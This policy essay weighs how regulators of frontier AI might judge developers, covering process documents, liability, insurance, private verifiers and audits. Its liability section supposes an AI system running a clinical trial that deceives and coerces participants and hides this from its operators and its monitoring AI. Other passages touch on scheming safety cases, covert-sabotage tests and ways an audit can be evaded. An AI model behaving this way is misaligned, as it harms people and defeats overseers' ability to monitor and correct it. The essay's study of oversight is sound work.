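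Their own report, for example, relies heavily on developers' published documents as evidence that the risks had grown since the veto. Anthropic had warned in February 2025 of a "substantial probability" that its next model would need the safeguards it reserves for models that could help people with basic technical training make weapons of mass destruction. Google had written that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed the company's early-warning threshold for help with serious cyberattacks. Without these documents, the state would have had a much weaker basis for acting.

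The "verify" half comes from cases of industry misconduct. Tobacco companies suppressed independent research on their products, and the oil industry publicly misrepresented climate risks described in companies' internal documents. Bommasani and colleagues say they aren't attributing the same motives to AI companies. They conclude only that governments should use an industry's expertise but have its claims checked independently. So they recommend mostly trusting developers to design safeguards, without taking their word that the safeguards work.

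In the Carnegie Endowment's report of November 2026, Ziosi and the other contributors defend the same approach as a first step. They write that SB 53 "will not, and should not, be the final chapter", and they want California to improve its ability to evaluate models and to make sure it hears about serious incidents. But they also describe risks that were hypothetical a year earlier as "serious, documented concerns". This complicates the argument, because light rules made sense as a way to gather evidence, and stopping at them becomes harder to justify as the evidence grows. If disclosure never leads to stricter rules, the state will have accepted the risk of waiting for little benefit.

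Some of the people who developed this approach have since joined AI companies. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who co-led the California study and contributed to the Carnegie report, is now at Anthropic, and Dean Ball, who advised on the Carnegie report, is now at OpenAI. Another contributor went to California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the developers' incident reports.

### The argument from luck

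Regulators would also have reason to examine the process even if results were easy to see, because results depend on luck as well as care. Suppose one developer has a 1% chance of causing a disaster each year and its rival has a 10% chance. If the risks are independent, neither has a disaster in about 89% of years, and in those years their records look the same. If the careful developer has a disaster first, a regulator who judges by results will punish it instead of its more reckless rival.

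People find it hard to judge a decision separately from its outcome. *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) reports five experiments in which people judged someone else's decision after learning how it turned out. In the first, 20 students rated 15 medical decisions from −3 (inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician chose a heart bypass for a 55-year-old man with chest pain. The operation would relieve the pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but it kills 8% of patients. The students' average rating was 0.85 when they read that the man survived and −0.05 when they read that he died. Across all the matched cases, success raised the rating by 0.70.

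Baron and Hershey asked the last eight students whether outcomes should affect ratings of a decision. Seven said no, but outcomes had affected their own ratings.

The students might have suspected that the physician knew something they didn't. The third experiment made this less plausible by using gambles on a fair roulette wheel. Forty people rated the decisions from −30 to 30. A man who gave up a guaranteed $200 for an 80% chance of $300 scored 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. When he took the $200 instead, he scored 15.1 if the gamble would have lost and 9.3 if it would have won.

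A bad result may just draw attention to the arguments against a decision. In the second experiment, 41 people also rated how important each argument was, and their ratings explained part of the effect for some decisions but not for others.

The last two experiments are closest to a regulator's problem, because they measured how far people would trust the decision-maker in future. In the fourth, 29 people predicted physicians' competence on a scale from 0 to 100. Good outcomes raised the prediction by 3.4 points on average, although participants were told that the physician who made the decision never carried out the procedure.

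In the fifth experiment, 111 students decided whether to let another student choose gambles on their behalf. That student had picked twice between an ordinary pack of cards and a "mystery" pack with an unknown share of red cards, and a red card won $20. Each participant read about only one history. In two of the four versions, the student tried the mystery pack first and then switched to the ordinary one:

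| What happened | More willing to let the student choose | Less willing | No change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Won both times | 13 | 1 | 15 |
| Lost both times | 3 | 12 | 14 |

The student who lost had reasoned better. A black card suggests that the mystery pack has few red ones, so switching made sense. The student who won gave up a pack just after seeing evidence that it was good.

Many people in these experiments resisted the bias, and in the first one, which had 20 students, almost half of the paired ratings were equal. But *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023) repeated that experiment with 692 people recruited online, under a plan registered in advance, and also found that outcomes affected how people rated the quality of decisions.

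Baron and Hershey suggest that when a decision turns out badly, it may help to analyse it again from the decision-maker's point of view, using what that person knew at the time. A regulator can do this only if the developer wrote down what it knew and why it went ahead. This seems to me the strongest link between the role of luck in outcomes and the need for documents, since without a record made beforehand, an investigator has little except the outcome and whatever the company says afterwards.

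Baron and Hershey point out a limit to this argument. Their participants knew everything relevant that the decision-maker knew, but regulators seldom do. When the judge knows less than the decision-maker, the outcome is legitimate evidence about the decision, especially if the decision-maker has a motive to mislead. A developer can therefore fairly ask not to be judged on its luck if it has opened its records, but its case is much weaker if it keeps them largely closed, as California accuses OpenAI of doing.

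### Can a regulator recognise a good process?

Coglianese and Lazer end their article with the most serious objection to their own view. If a regulator can't measure the results and doesn't know which methods work, it may not be able to tell good management from bad either. An official can confirm that a developer tested its model for covert sabotage, but may not know whether the test would catch any. The firm's superior knowledge can also be a drawback, because the firm can leave out of its plan any hazard that only it can find.

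American meat inspection had this problem. Every plant had inspectors, but they lacked the expertise to judge a plant's plan and could check only whether the plant followed it. Officials in the two largest inspection offices said they might need up to five more years to review all the plans.

Part of the reply is that a regulator doesn't always have to judge the plan. In Coglianese and Lazer's model, planning costs a firm C, and carrying out the plan brings it a payoff M, which it learns only by planning. Left alone, the firm plans if its expected payoff, E(M), is greater than C, and carries out the plan if M turns out to be positive. Suppose there is a 10% chance that planning reveals a way to save $1 million, and otherwise it reveals nothing useful. Then:

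E(M) = 0.10 × $1,000,000 = $100,000

A firm won't plan if planning costs more than it expects to gain, even if it would willingly act on a good discovery. In that case the regulator only has to require planning, and checking the firm's effort is enough, such as whether it hired qualified people and studied the causes of accidents. Massachusetts relies on this approach when it requires heavy users of toxic chemicals to plan reductions but not to carry them out.

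Severe AI risks are unlikely to be so convenient, because the right response may be to delay a profitable release. The regulator then has to enforce the plan as well, which changes the firm's calculation. Add a 10% chance that planning uncovers a problem the regulator will force the firm to spend $2 million fixing:

E(M) = 0.10 × $1,000,000 − 0.10 × $2,000,000 = −$100,000

The firm then has an incentive not to look for dangers. A law that punishes developers for breaking their frameworks, regardless of how hard they looked, creates some of the same incentive. Coglianese and Lazer think the most common cases are probably those where the regulator must police both the planning and the follow-through, and these are also the most demanding.

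For these cases, the regulator needs the firm's underlying data and people who can understand it. When the Department of Agriculture reviewed 47 meat plants in depth, it found significant violations at 44, and in 42 of them the hazard analysis was incomplete. Compliance was dismal, but qualified reviewers could recognise a bad plan without waiting for anyone to fall ill. Reviewing AI safety plans is harder, because food scientists know roughly what a complete list of hazards looks like and nobody has such a list for frontier models.

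A regulator of frontier AI would have one advantage over food inspectors because it would oversee only a few large developers. Canada approves fish processors' plans in advance, while the American regulator, which has fewer resources for each site, reads them afterwards. An AI regulator should have the resources to approve a handful of companies' plans in advance. Auditors could supply some of the expertise. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues that publication alone can't establish whether safeguards exist, because many of the details are confidential and take an expert to interpret, whereas an auditor can read them in private and publish a conclusion. But an auditor whom the developer chooses and pays has a reason to be lenient, so the regulator would have to judge the auditor too.

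The best reply is probably that a lack of expertise is a problem for every kind of regulation, and that it is easier to spot a bad process than to certify a good one. An official who can't assess a safety plan can't write a technical standard either, and one who waits for results may not learn of the danger until it causes a catastrophe. The outsiders who reviewed DeepMind's safety case couldn't measure the risk of scheming, but they could see that the company had never defined "severe harm". A regulator with the power to reject such documents could force developers to do better work. It would have much weaker grounds for relying on the plans it accepted, since a plan with no visible faults can still overlook the most important hazard.

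## The case for judging developers by outcomes

People who want regulators to judge AI developers by outcomes point out that a company can write excellent safety documents about a dangerous system. The public cares about deaths, break-ins and financial losses, and safety documents matter to it only if they help prevent those things. On this view, a regulator should hold developers accountable for the harm their systems cause and leave them to work out how to avoid it.

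R Street, an American think tank that favours limited government, made an early version of the argument in *The Most Important Principle for AI Regulation* (2023). It borrowed the slogan "Regulate performance, not process" and worried mostly about innovation. It argued that officials who inspect a developer's data and models before anyone has come to harm are guessing about hypothetical dangers. It preferred to wait for evidence of harm and then use powers that agencies already had. One of its examples is the February 2023 recall of Tesla's self-driving software, in which the road safety regulator made the company update more than 300,000 cars.

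Others accept the premise but want developers to face much heavier consequences than R Street does. They disagree mainly about who should set the target and who should pay when a developer misses it.

### Standards that fix a result

In Canada, a soft toy fails its safety test if the fabric, held at 45 degrees, catches fire within a second of touching a flame and the flame then travels 127 millimetres in seven seconds or less. The inspector doesn't need to know how the factory treated the fabric. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) uses this example to show that most AI rules lack a measurable limit. Western governments tell developers to manage risks to health or fundamental rights without specifying how much risk is acceptable or how to measure it.

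A Chinese standard for generative AI requires a model to refuse at least 95% of the sampled questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of those it should answer, so a developer can't pass by making the model refuse everything. But developers compile the question banks themselves, and a refusal rate is a test result rather than a real-world outcome.

The argument against relying on documented processes is that somebody has to guess the right procedures in advance. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) makes this criticism of the EU AI Act. An official can confirm that a company ran its tests and completed its documents without judging the quality of either. Whether this makes anyone safer depends on how well legislators predicted which procedures would prevent harm. A requirement that suits credit scoring may not suit the moderation of online content,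 and the rules may miss dangers that nobody foresaw when the Act was adopted in 2024. The criticism applies less directly to California's SB 53, which lets developers choose most of the procedures, but safety then depends on the developers' guesses.

A duty to achieve a result is attractive for AI because even the people who run a system often can't explain what it did. In a Dutch case, the tax authority used an automated scoring system that marked thousands of benefit applicants from certain minorities as suspected fraudsters. The authority argued that no human had decided to discriminate and that a poorly understood AI model was at fault. The data protection regulator rejected this excuse because an organisation that deploys such a system and uses its output is responsible for the result.

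Reed and colleagues found that duties of this kind become less strict in practice. Regulators publish guidance on how to comply and then go easier on firms that followed it. They also find it hard to justify a severe penalty for one failure when even good management can only reduce a risk. The result is something like "due diligence", which is stricter than reasonable care but well short of an absolute duty. A regulator could refuse to publish guidance, but firms would then complain, with some justification, that they couldn't tell how much caution was enough.

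### Making developers pay for harm

Liability does not require a regulator to set a target. A developer earns the profits from releasing a model, while other people bear much of the risk. Suppose a safeguard costs $5 million and would remove a 1% chance of $1 billion in damage to others. It would prevent $10 million in expected damage, so it is worth buying. A developer that will never pay for the damage saves $5 million by skipping the safeguard, but one that expects to pay in full will buy it, even if no regulator reads its files.

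Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, is the main advocate of judging AI developers by outcomes. *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) compares this approach with a carbon tax. A carbon tax works because each tonne adds a roughly known amount of harm, whereas nobody can calculate in advance how much risk a given decision at an AI company adds. But harms from AI should be easier to trace to whoever caused them than harms from carbon, so courts can make those responsible pay damages afterwards.

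How far liability frees a regulator or judge from studying the developer's process depends on the type of liability. Under negligence, a victim must show that the developer failed to take reasonable care, so procedures and documents become central to the case. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites a 1932 American case about a tugboat without a working radio receiver. Most tugs had none, but the court still found a breach of duty because a radio cost little compared with the cargo it could have saved. By the same reasoning, a voluntary safety standard for AI could gain legal force once a court treats it as reasonable practice.

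Strict liability makes a developer pay for harm its system causes, however careful the developer was. Courts already apply it to unusually dangerous activities, and Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* gives the examples of blasting with dynamite and keeping a pet tiger. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a model bill for American states, would extend it to catastrophic harm from frontier models. The institute argues that victims can't prove negligence when a few companies hold the evidence. Weil adds that negligence liability only pushes developers to adopt established precautions. Nobody yet knows how to make very capable systems safe, so he wants developers to profit from inventing better ones too.

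Geistfeld warns in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* (2026) that strict liability could leave the people it protects worse off if it raises their insurance costs by more than the added safety is worth. Dean Ball objects in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that most injury claims end in dismissal or settlement, so courts seldom establish what happened or set a precedent. Weil answers that legislators can write clear liability rules before the first disaster. Developers change their behaviour because they expect to pay, and that expectation doesn't require many trials.

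### Charging for near misses

Ordinary damages don't adequately deter harm that would bankrupt the company. A developer with $50 billion in assets loses the same amount whether it causes $50 billion or $5 trillion in damage. Weil therefore wants courts to charge a company for the catastrophe it could have caused, while it can still pay.

In one hypothetical case, an AI system running a clinical trial can't recruit enough people honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into joining. It hides this from its operators and the AI that monitors it. The drug injures 100 participants, who each suffer $100,000 of harm. The court also finds that releasing such a system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion.

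Ordinary damages: 100 × $100,000 = $10 million

Expected cost of the catastrophe: 0.002 × $1 trillion = $2 billion

Punitive damages per participant: $2 billion ÷ 100 = $20 million

Each participant would receive punitive damages 200 times as large as the injury. American courts generally require malice or recklessness before they award punitive damages and are wary of high multiples. Weil thinks state courts or legislatures could change this, but Trout objects in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) that the change would affect all of injury law and might violate the constitutional guarantee of due process. Trout also doubts that developers could learn clearly from such unpredictable awards what to fix.

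In *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, Weil wants developers to expect to pay roughly as much as the harm they expect to cause. In the example, a $2 billion award achieves this only if the near miss was certain to happen and reach court. If the chance of that was 10%, the developer would pay $200 million on average, a tenth of the expected harm. The award would have to be $20 billion to match the full expected harm, and $200 billion if the chance was 1%. An award of $200 billion might bankrupt the company and recreate the original problem.

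Someone also has to estimate the 0.2%. Weil replies that any safety policy depends on such estimates, and that a jury that has seen a system fail knows more than an official who must decide before release. This is a fair reply to people who prefer regulators, but a jury would probably look for the estimate in the developer's own risk assessments, and a company that expected this would have a reason not to write candid ones.

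### Regulatory markets

Hadfield and Clark, who first proposed regulatory markets for AI in 2019, want governments to set the required outcomes and private firms to work out how to achieve them. (Clark works at Anthropic.) They think legislators lack the technical knowledge to write detailed rules, but they object to leaving the details to industry bodies because many of the choices are political. Under an international standard for AI management, for instance, a business must set objectives such as fairness but can decide what fairness means.

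Under their scheme, the government would set an outcome, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, and license several private regulators that could show their methods achieve it. Every car company would have to hire one. A private regulator might demand data from the vehicles and use machine learning to spot dangerous driving before it caused a crash. The government would track accidents among each regulator's clients and suspend or revoke the licence of a regulator whose clients crashed too often. The regulators would compete on cost and efficiency. In theory, they couldn't compete by offering weaker protection, because they would lose their licences.

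Accidents are common enough to count, but the government can't wait for a rate to emerge for biological weapons, the example Hadfield and Clark use for frontier AI. Developers would have to hire a licensed red-teaming company, and a group of experts would decide whether the company's methods justified "high confidence" that attackers couldn't get useful help from the model. The experts would be judging evidence, much as a regulator does when it reads a safety case, although the developer would no longer make that judgment alone.

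Several American legislators like the idea. Connecticut has created a pilot with up to five "independent verification organizations", and the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in the House in July 2026, would require the largest developers to hire licensed ones. Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes the model, compares verification to crash-testing a product rather than auditing whether a lab kept its word, in the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*. But in Weil's account, verifiers under the FRONTIER Act would audit developers' efforts to manage risk, which sounds closer to an audit than a crash test.

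### Who chooses the verifier

The developer would usually choose and pay the verifier. Weil (2026), in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, expects developers to look for a lenient one, as banks did with credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Competition, which is supposed to improve verification, would then make it worse. Weil thinks the temptation is greatest when passing protects the developer from lawsuits, as it would have under the version of California's SB 813 that he criticised. Under Connecticut's pilot, certification helps a company in court but does not shield it entirely.

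Hadfield and Clark acknowledge the danger. They rely on governments to check results and revoke licences, and they hope that rival regulators will expose cheats. They also argue that watching five or ten private regulators is easier than watching 1,000 companies. That may be true of self-driving cars or facial recognition, but only a handful of companies build frontier models, so watching the verifiers could be as much work as watching the developers. Hadfield and Clark also say that competition among regulators would be hard to sustain with only two or three companies to regulate. Weil argues that a government with enough expertise to catch lenient verifiers would have little need to outsource the work.

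Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* replies that the builder, the tester and the standard-setter would be separate bodies. But separating them doesn't determine who picks the tester. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes a pooled fund that would select and pay the testers, which addresses the problem more directly.

Weil would instead require developers to carry liability insurance. The insurer would do the verifier's job and could hire the same specialists, but it would pay the claims if it misjudged the risk. It would lose money if it charged too little and lose the customer if it charged too much. It could also make coverage depend on safety fixes. The government would set a minimum amount of coverage and check that insurers could pay, which it could do without understanding AI models.

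Weil's historical example is Underwriters Laboratories, whose safety mark appears on billions of products. Fire insurers backed its predecessor in 1894 because they paid for fires caused by faulty electrical equipment. Manufacturers now pay for the tests, but Weil thinks the arrangement still works because a fault would usually hurt the people who buy the products. When an AI agent attacks a company that never used it, the developer's customers have much less reason to demand better testing.

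Insurers don't always behave this way. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, reviews a literature in which some insurers enforced safety codes and paid for safety research, while others underpriced risks to win market share or encouraged clients to comply superficially and hide information. Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, concludes that ordinary competition won't produce the best result for frontier AI. He prefers a single specialised insurer, ideally a mutual owned by its policyholders, that covers the main developers for catastrophic risks. This insurer would gain from safety research that any one developer might neglect because rivals would benefit too.

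An insurer also has to be able to check a company's internal practices. According to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, insurers can't tell which models their customers use or whether the safeguards those customers describe exist. Risk & Insurance's *Restricted AI Models and Opaque Benchmarks Threaten the Emerging AI Insurance Market* (2026) reports a similar worry about Anthropic's Mythos, which only selected partners could use. Weil answers that insurers would charge more for systems they couldn't evaluate, so developers would save money by being open. His scheme would still use safety documents, but they would be read by insurers, who lose money if they believe a bad one.

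### Harm too large for anyone to pay

COVID-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, and Weil accepts that no private insurer could cover an AI catastrophe on that scale. Insurers would price only the harms they could pay for. For larger harms, an insurer has no more at stake than a paid auditor, so Weil would also make insurers publish their risk assessments and would keep public oversight of the most extreme risks. A fine for missing a performance standard has the same limit as damages, because a company can't pay more than it has. A private regulator whose client caused a catastrophe would lose its licence, a small penalty compared with the harm.

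One remedy is to enlarge the pool of money. American law makes the operators of all licensed nuclear reactors contribute after an accident at any of them, and Weil suggests that frontier developers could share the cost of a catastrophe similarly. This would also give each developer a reason to care how its rivals behave. The government could cover losses above that pool, as it does for terrorism, but the terrorism scheme is capped at $100 billion a year, less than 1% of the estimated cost of COVID-19. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* proposes that developers sponsor catastrophe bonds, whose buyers earn high interest but lose their money if a specified disaster happens.

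Trout's *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) takes the nuclear example further and proposes capping what a developer owes, since bankruptcy imposes a cap anyway. Weil rejected this in 2024, arguing that a cap makes sense for nuclear power because regulators know how to make a reactor safe, but that they don't know how to make AI safe.

Weil's better reply is that many precautions work against harms of every size. The attack on Hugging Face involved weakened safeguards and a failure of containment, and a far worse incident might begin the same way. A developer that fixed those problems to avoid ordinary claims would also reduce the chance of a catastrophe. This argument is plausible for containment and the security of model weights, but it is weaker if a model behaves well until it has an opportunity to do enormous damage. In *The limits of liability*, Weil (2024) concedes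 that charging developers for near misses fails if a catastrophe comes without warning. He also accepts, in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, that developers might learn to prevent the smaller incidents without doing much to prevent a catastrophe. He would therefore set higher damages where preventing the smaller harm would also do most to prevent the larger one.

### Harm that nobody can trace

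Liability works only when a court can hold a particular developer responsible for a harm. Weil thinks a court could plausibly hold Meta liable if a terrorist group used a modified version of a model Meta had released openly to build a biological weapon. But if Chinese developers learned from the model, OpenAI hurried to stay ahead of them, and OpenAI's next system hurt someone, no court would make Meta pay for its contribution to the harm. Election interference is similarly hard to turn into a legal claim, and Weil leaves such cases to other kinds of regulation.

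Harm can also be hard to trace along a single supply chain. One company trains the model, another adapts it, and a bank or hospital uses it. Reed and colleagues point out that the combination may fail even if each of them makes a reasonable choice. One solution, also from Trout's nuclear comparison, is to make the developer solely liable for listed catastrophes, so that victims needn't work out which company was at fault. This makes claims simpler, but a developer may then pay for harm it couldn't have prevented.

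Performance standards and regulatory markets work better where harm can be measured across many cases. A government can see that cars overseen by one private regulator crash more often than cars overseen by others, without proving what caused any particular crash. It would struggle to measure the harm from election interference this way, because nobody knows how the vote would have gone without the interference.

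### Harm that nobody can undo

Waiting, as R Street prefers, works best when a mistake is reversible. Tesla could correct the software in its cars, but a developer can't recall model weights after thieves have copied them, and compensation can't reverse a death. Weil replies that liability influences developers before the harm, when they decide how much care to take. This depends on executives taking a remote risk seriously while competing for an enormous market, and Trout lists overconfident founders among the industry's problems.

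Supporters of judging developers by outcomes tend to add a check before release. The government could require a licensed verifier's approval. Weil's 2024 proposal would bar a developer from deploying a potentially dangerous model unless it could buy insurance or persuade investors to put up enough money to cover the risk. He calls this "a bit of a hybrid" between liability and advance regulation. It would let a more cautious party decide whether the model is released, but that party would have no outcomes to judge yet and would have to rely on tests, the developer's documents and whatever access it could negotiate.

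## The case for deference that outside challenge must earn

Anyone who has to approve a model before release needs to know when to believe the developer's documents. People who hold the third view think a regulator should weigh a developer's reasoning by how well it has survived challenge from people who gain nothing from its conclusion.

Safety engineers can define "survived challenge" fairly precisely. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* describes how outside reviewers listed the case's "defeaters", meaning reasons why a step in the argument might fail. Under their method, confidence is justified once no credible doubt remains that could change the conclusion. A developer can look for defeaters in its own case, but it has less reason to look hard. Surviving a careless search is very weak evidence that a case is sound, so a regulator needs to know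 who searched and what they had access to.

### What a challenge requires

Challengers first need access to the evidence. The reviewers of DeepMind's safety case worked mainly from published documents and could not find much of what a safety engineer would ask for. They did not know whether the case covered only the model or also its tools, memory and filters. They found no hazard analysis and no account of what would invalidate the case, even though it relied on the model lacking certain abilities, some of which Google was presumably trying to improve. DeepMind may have had all this on file, but outsiders can't tell whether an unpublished analysis exists.

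Access also has to be a right, because a developer that can refuse it can choose its critics. In May 2026, before the European Commission could enforce its powers over these models, OpenAI offered it access to GPT-5.5 Cyber. Anthropic had made no such offer for Mythos after four or five meetings, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*.

Challengers then need standing, which means someone with authority has to consider their objection. The Midas Project could publish its accusations against OpenAI, but under SB 53 only the Attorney General could take the company to court over them.

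The developer should have to answer each objection in writing, or it can reply to the weakest and ignore the strongest. Written answers also reduce the expertise a regulator needs, because an official who would not have found a flaw in a test for covert sabotage may still notice that the developer's reply doesn't address it. This partly solves the problem that officials can't easily tell good management from bad.

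Finally, someone other than the author has to decide whether the answer is good enough. METR and Anthropic could publish their disagreements, but nobody had the job of settling them. In Britain, the Commons committee would give ministers the final say on acceptable risk.

Challengers with nothing to gain are harder to find. Jefferson Public Radio's *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that evaluators sign contracts with the companies whose products they evaluate. Tech Policy Press points out that some also own shares in AI companies or may later work for one. Regulators have long had to deal with friendly reviewers, and the most developed proposal for doing so is more than 30 years old.

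### A third party at the table

*Responsive Regulation* (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1992) cites a study of 96 Australian agencies, which found that regulators were more cooperative when they dealt with few companies in a single industry and the same inspectors kept meeting the same firms. These conditions also make it easier for a firm to win an inspector over. They are extreme in frontier AI, which has a handful of developers and a small pool of experts who move between companies and government. Rotating inspectors would make them harder to corrupt, but it would also destroy the trust that lets both sides find sensible solutions.

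Their model of the problem uses an invented example of sulphur pollution, taken from the political scientist John Scholz:

| | Agency is flexible | Agency insists on every rule |
|---|---|---|
| Firm pursues the purpose of the rules | 100 tons removed, firm pays $2 million | 125 tons removed, firm pays $4 million |
| Firm evades | 50 tons removed, firm pays $1 million | 75 tons removed, firm pays $3 million |

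Regardless of what the other side does, the firm saves $1 million by evading and the agency removes 25 more tons by insisting on every rule. If both follow these incentives, the agency removes 75 tons and the firm spends $3 million, which is worse for both than cooperation. When they expect to keep dealing with each other, the agency can do better with "tit for tat", which means cooperating until the firm cheats, punishing the cheating, and forgiving the firm once it complies. A captured agency stays flexible even when the firm evades, so it removes only 50 tons.

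Ayres and Braithwaite's remedy is "tripartism", which adds a public-interest group as a third player. The group gets all the information the regulator has, a seat at the negotiations, and the same power to sue or prosecute. A firm that wants to cheat then has to win over the group as well as the regulator. Suppose capturing the agency would cost $10 million and gain the firm $25 million. If two groups have these rights and each also costs $10 million to capture, the total cost rises to $30 million, which is more than the firm would gain. The real cost could be even higher, because some activists can't be bought.

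The group also needs oversight, so Ayres and Braithwaite want its position to be "contestable", meaning that rival groups, or rivals inside the group, can replace a representative who has sold out. This works only if members learn about the deals. Ayres and Braithwaite allow the group to have interests of its own. A trade union could challenge employers on workplace safety, and an association of car rental firms might be a good critic of car makers, because neither profits when the regulated company wrongly declares its product safe. Requiring that a critic have no such stake is more realistic for AI than requiring complete neutrality.

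Ayres and Braithwaite describe their case as purely theoretical, though most Australian states had recently given elected union safety representatives similar rights. They also discuss a study of joint safety committees at American workplaces, where managers and workers usually agreed on a practical fix without asking whether the law required it. In serious disputes, managers sometimes simply announced the answer.

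AI lacks an obvious equivalent of the union representative. Nursing home residents know every day whether the food arrives cold, while the inspector visits once a year. Most people a frontier model might harm can't observe anything useful about it beforehand. The developer's staff can, which is a good reason to protect whistleblowers, but the third party would mostly have to be an expert organisation with guaranteed access.

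### The oversight pyramid

Ayres and Braithwaite also want regulators to have a range of responses, arranged as a pyramid. Officials start at the base, where they do most of their work, by trying to persuade a firm to comply. If that fails, they send a warning letter, then impose a civil penalty, then prosecute, then suspend the firm's licence, and finally revoke it. If the firm improves, they can move back down.

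A regulator whose only power is drastic can't credibly threaten to use it over minor offences. If an official can punish a television station only by taking it off the air, the station knows that a small violation won't lead to punishment. Firms also gain from stalling, because each month of negotiation postpones the cost of compliance, but the prospect of a heavier response removes that gain. Ayres and Braithwaite expect regulators with very tough powers to need them least often.

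A second pyramid, for whole industries, runs from self-regulation to detailed government rules and automatic punishment. "Enforced self-regulation" falls between them. A company writes its own rules, a public body ratifies them, and the state enforces them if the company fails to. SB 53 resembles this arrangement without the ratification.

A regulator could order its degrees of deference in the same way. It would first check that the developer had followed its framework, and test the developer's reasoning if it found problems. If the reasoning looked weak, it would redo the assessment, and it could restrict the model if the developer didn't cooperate. Braithwaite, in *responsive regulation*, recommends trying the gentler strategies until they fail. That is dangerous when the first failure could be a catastrophe, so for a model that might help someone build a biological weapon, the regulator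 should start with a stricter step.

### Four levels of audit

*Frontier AI Auditing* ranks audits by how much the auditor still has to take on trust. Its many contributors were led by Miles Brundage, who used to run policy research at OpenAI and now heads the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit that promotes independent audits.

| Level | What the auditor does | What could still escape | Rough cost |
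|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | Tests one system for a few weeks, without seeing inside the model, and reads a few internal documents | Gaps between documents and practice, and any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| 2. Moderate | Spends months with internal safety documents and partial access to the models, interviews staff and repeats some of the company's tests | Problems in areas it didn't sample, hidden training runs and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
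| 3. High | Has full access for years and can examine any decision | Tampering with the monitoring itself, or collusion between several parties | Several million dollars a year |
| 4. Very high | Checks continuously, down to the hardware, with several teams and unannounced inspections | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and his colleagues recommend the first level for all frontier developers and the second, in the near term, for the most advanced. In January 2026 they expected the second to be feasible by mid-2026. They thought the third might be ready in early 2027 and the fourth in late 2027, but only if serious investment began soon. The fourth is meant to be strong enough to verify an agreement between the United States and China.

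These levels are useful to a regulator because "independently audited" can describe almost any degree of scrutiny. An auditor at the first level takes the company's statements largely at face value, so a favourable report is evidence that the company wasn't obviously careless, but almost no evidence that it told the truth.

Even an accurate audit can mislead. The public model might be well controlled, as the auditor found, while a riskier internal version has wider permissions. Or the company might relax a filter the week after the audit. *Frontier AI Auditing* therefore recommends that auditors state the conditions each conclusion depends on, and that certificates lapse or drop a level automatically when those conditions change.

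The proposal includes much of what a contested review needs. If a company refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should draw an unfavourable conclusion. The company can correct errors and have its objections recorded, and an arbitrator can settle disputes. At the third level and above, someone other than the company has to pay. The main weakness is that outsiders may see only a summary, so the public has to trust the auditor. AVERI also has interests to declare. The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits* reports that its funders include employees of leading AI companies and a company that insures AI.

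### Tests that outsiders can replay

In *Safety Cases We Can Check — Together!* (2026), Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, wants to reduce the need to trust a particular auditor. Tang points out that outsiders can't currently confirm that the model they are using is the one the developer tested, and that the name "Model 4.5" might refer to a different model tomorrow.

Tang proposes three steps. First, the developer publishes a hash, a short code computed from a file, for each version of the model it deploys. In practice, any change to the file changes the code. Second, the developer runs its safety tests inside a protected part of a computer that creates a tamper-proof record of the inputs and complete transcripts. Third, it places an identical copy of the model in escrow and commits in advance to when the copy will be released, for instance once public models surpass it on every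 risk being tracked. Anyone could check the hash, rerun the tests and compare the results after the release. Before the release, the developer could use cryptographic proofs to show that this model produced the recorded answers, without revealing its weights.

The long wait limits how much this can help with a release decision. But a developer that knows people will eventually replay its tests has a reason to include the bad results.

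Replaying a test can't make it a good test, though. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) quotes Alex Mallen, a researcher at the nonprofit Redwood Research, on how hard it is to learn much from test results about a model's behavior outside the settings where it was tested. Tang's scheme could catch a developer that swapped models or deleted transcripts, but not one that honestly ran an uninformative test.

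### Judgments presented as methods

Outsiders may also miss a choice because the developer presents it as a technical detail. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) gives an example from OpenAI's safety document for GPT-6 Astra. When the model refused a dangerous task in a test of its abilities, OpenAI counted the refusal as a success, on the assumption that the model could have done the task. This may overstate how dangerous the model is. Overstating the danger is probably better than understating it, but that is still a judgment about which error is worse.

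According to the same document, Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor. OpenAI released the model anyway, relying mainly on the model's alignment, and promised not to accept any further loss of monitorability. Better measurements could show how much harder monitoring had become, but not how much loss is acceptable. Martino Lena's third example is Anthropic's decision not to give Britain's AI Security Institute access to Mythos 5.1 before release. Days later, Anthropic's chief executive committed the company to hosting outside evaluators.

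Martino Lena wants the EU's AI Office to publish a taxonomy of the steps at which developers have to make such choices, from identifying risks to monitoring the model after release. Developers would record each decision and the principles behind it under the matching heading. They could still choose as they liked, but officials could compare their choices and ask a developer why its choices kept differing from the others'. The EU's code already requires developers to justify the level of risk they accept. Under the taxonomy, the regulator rather than the developer would decide which other choices need explaining.

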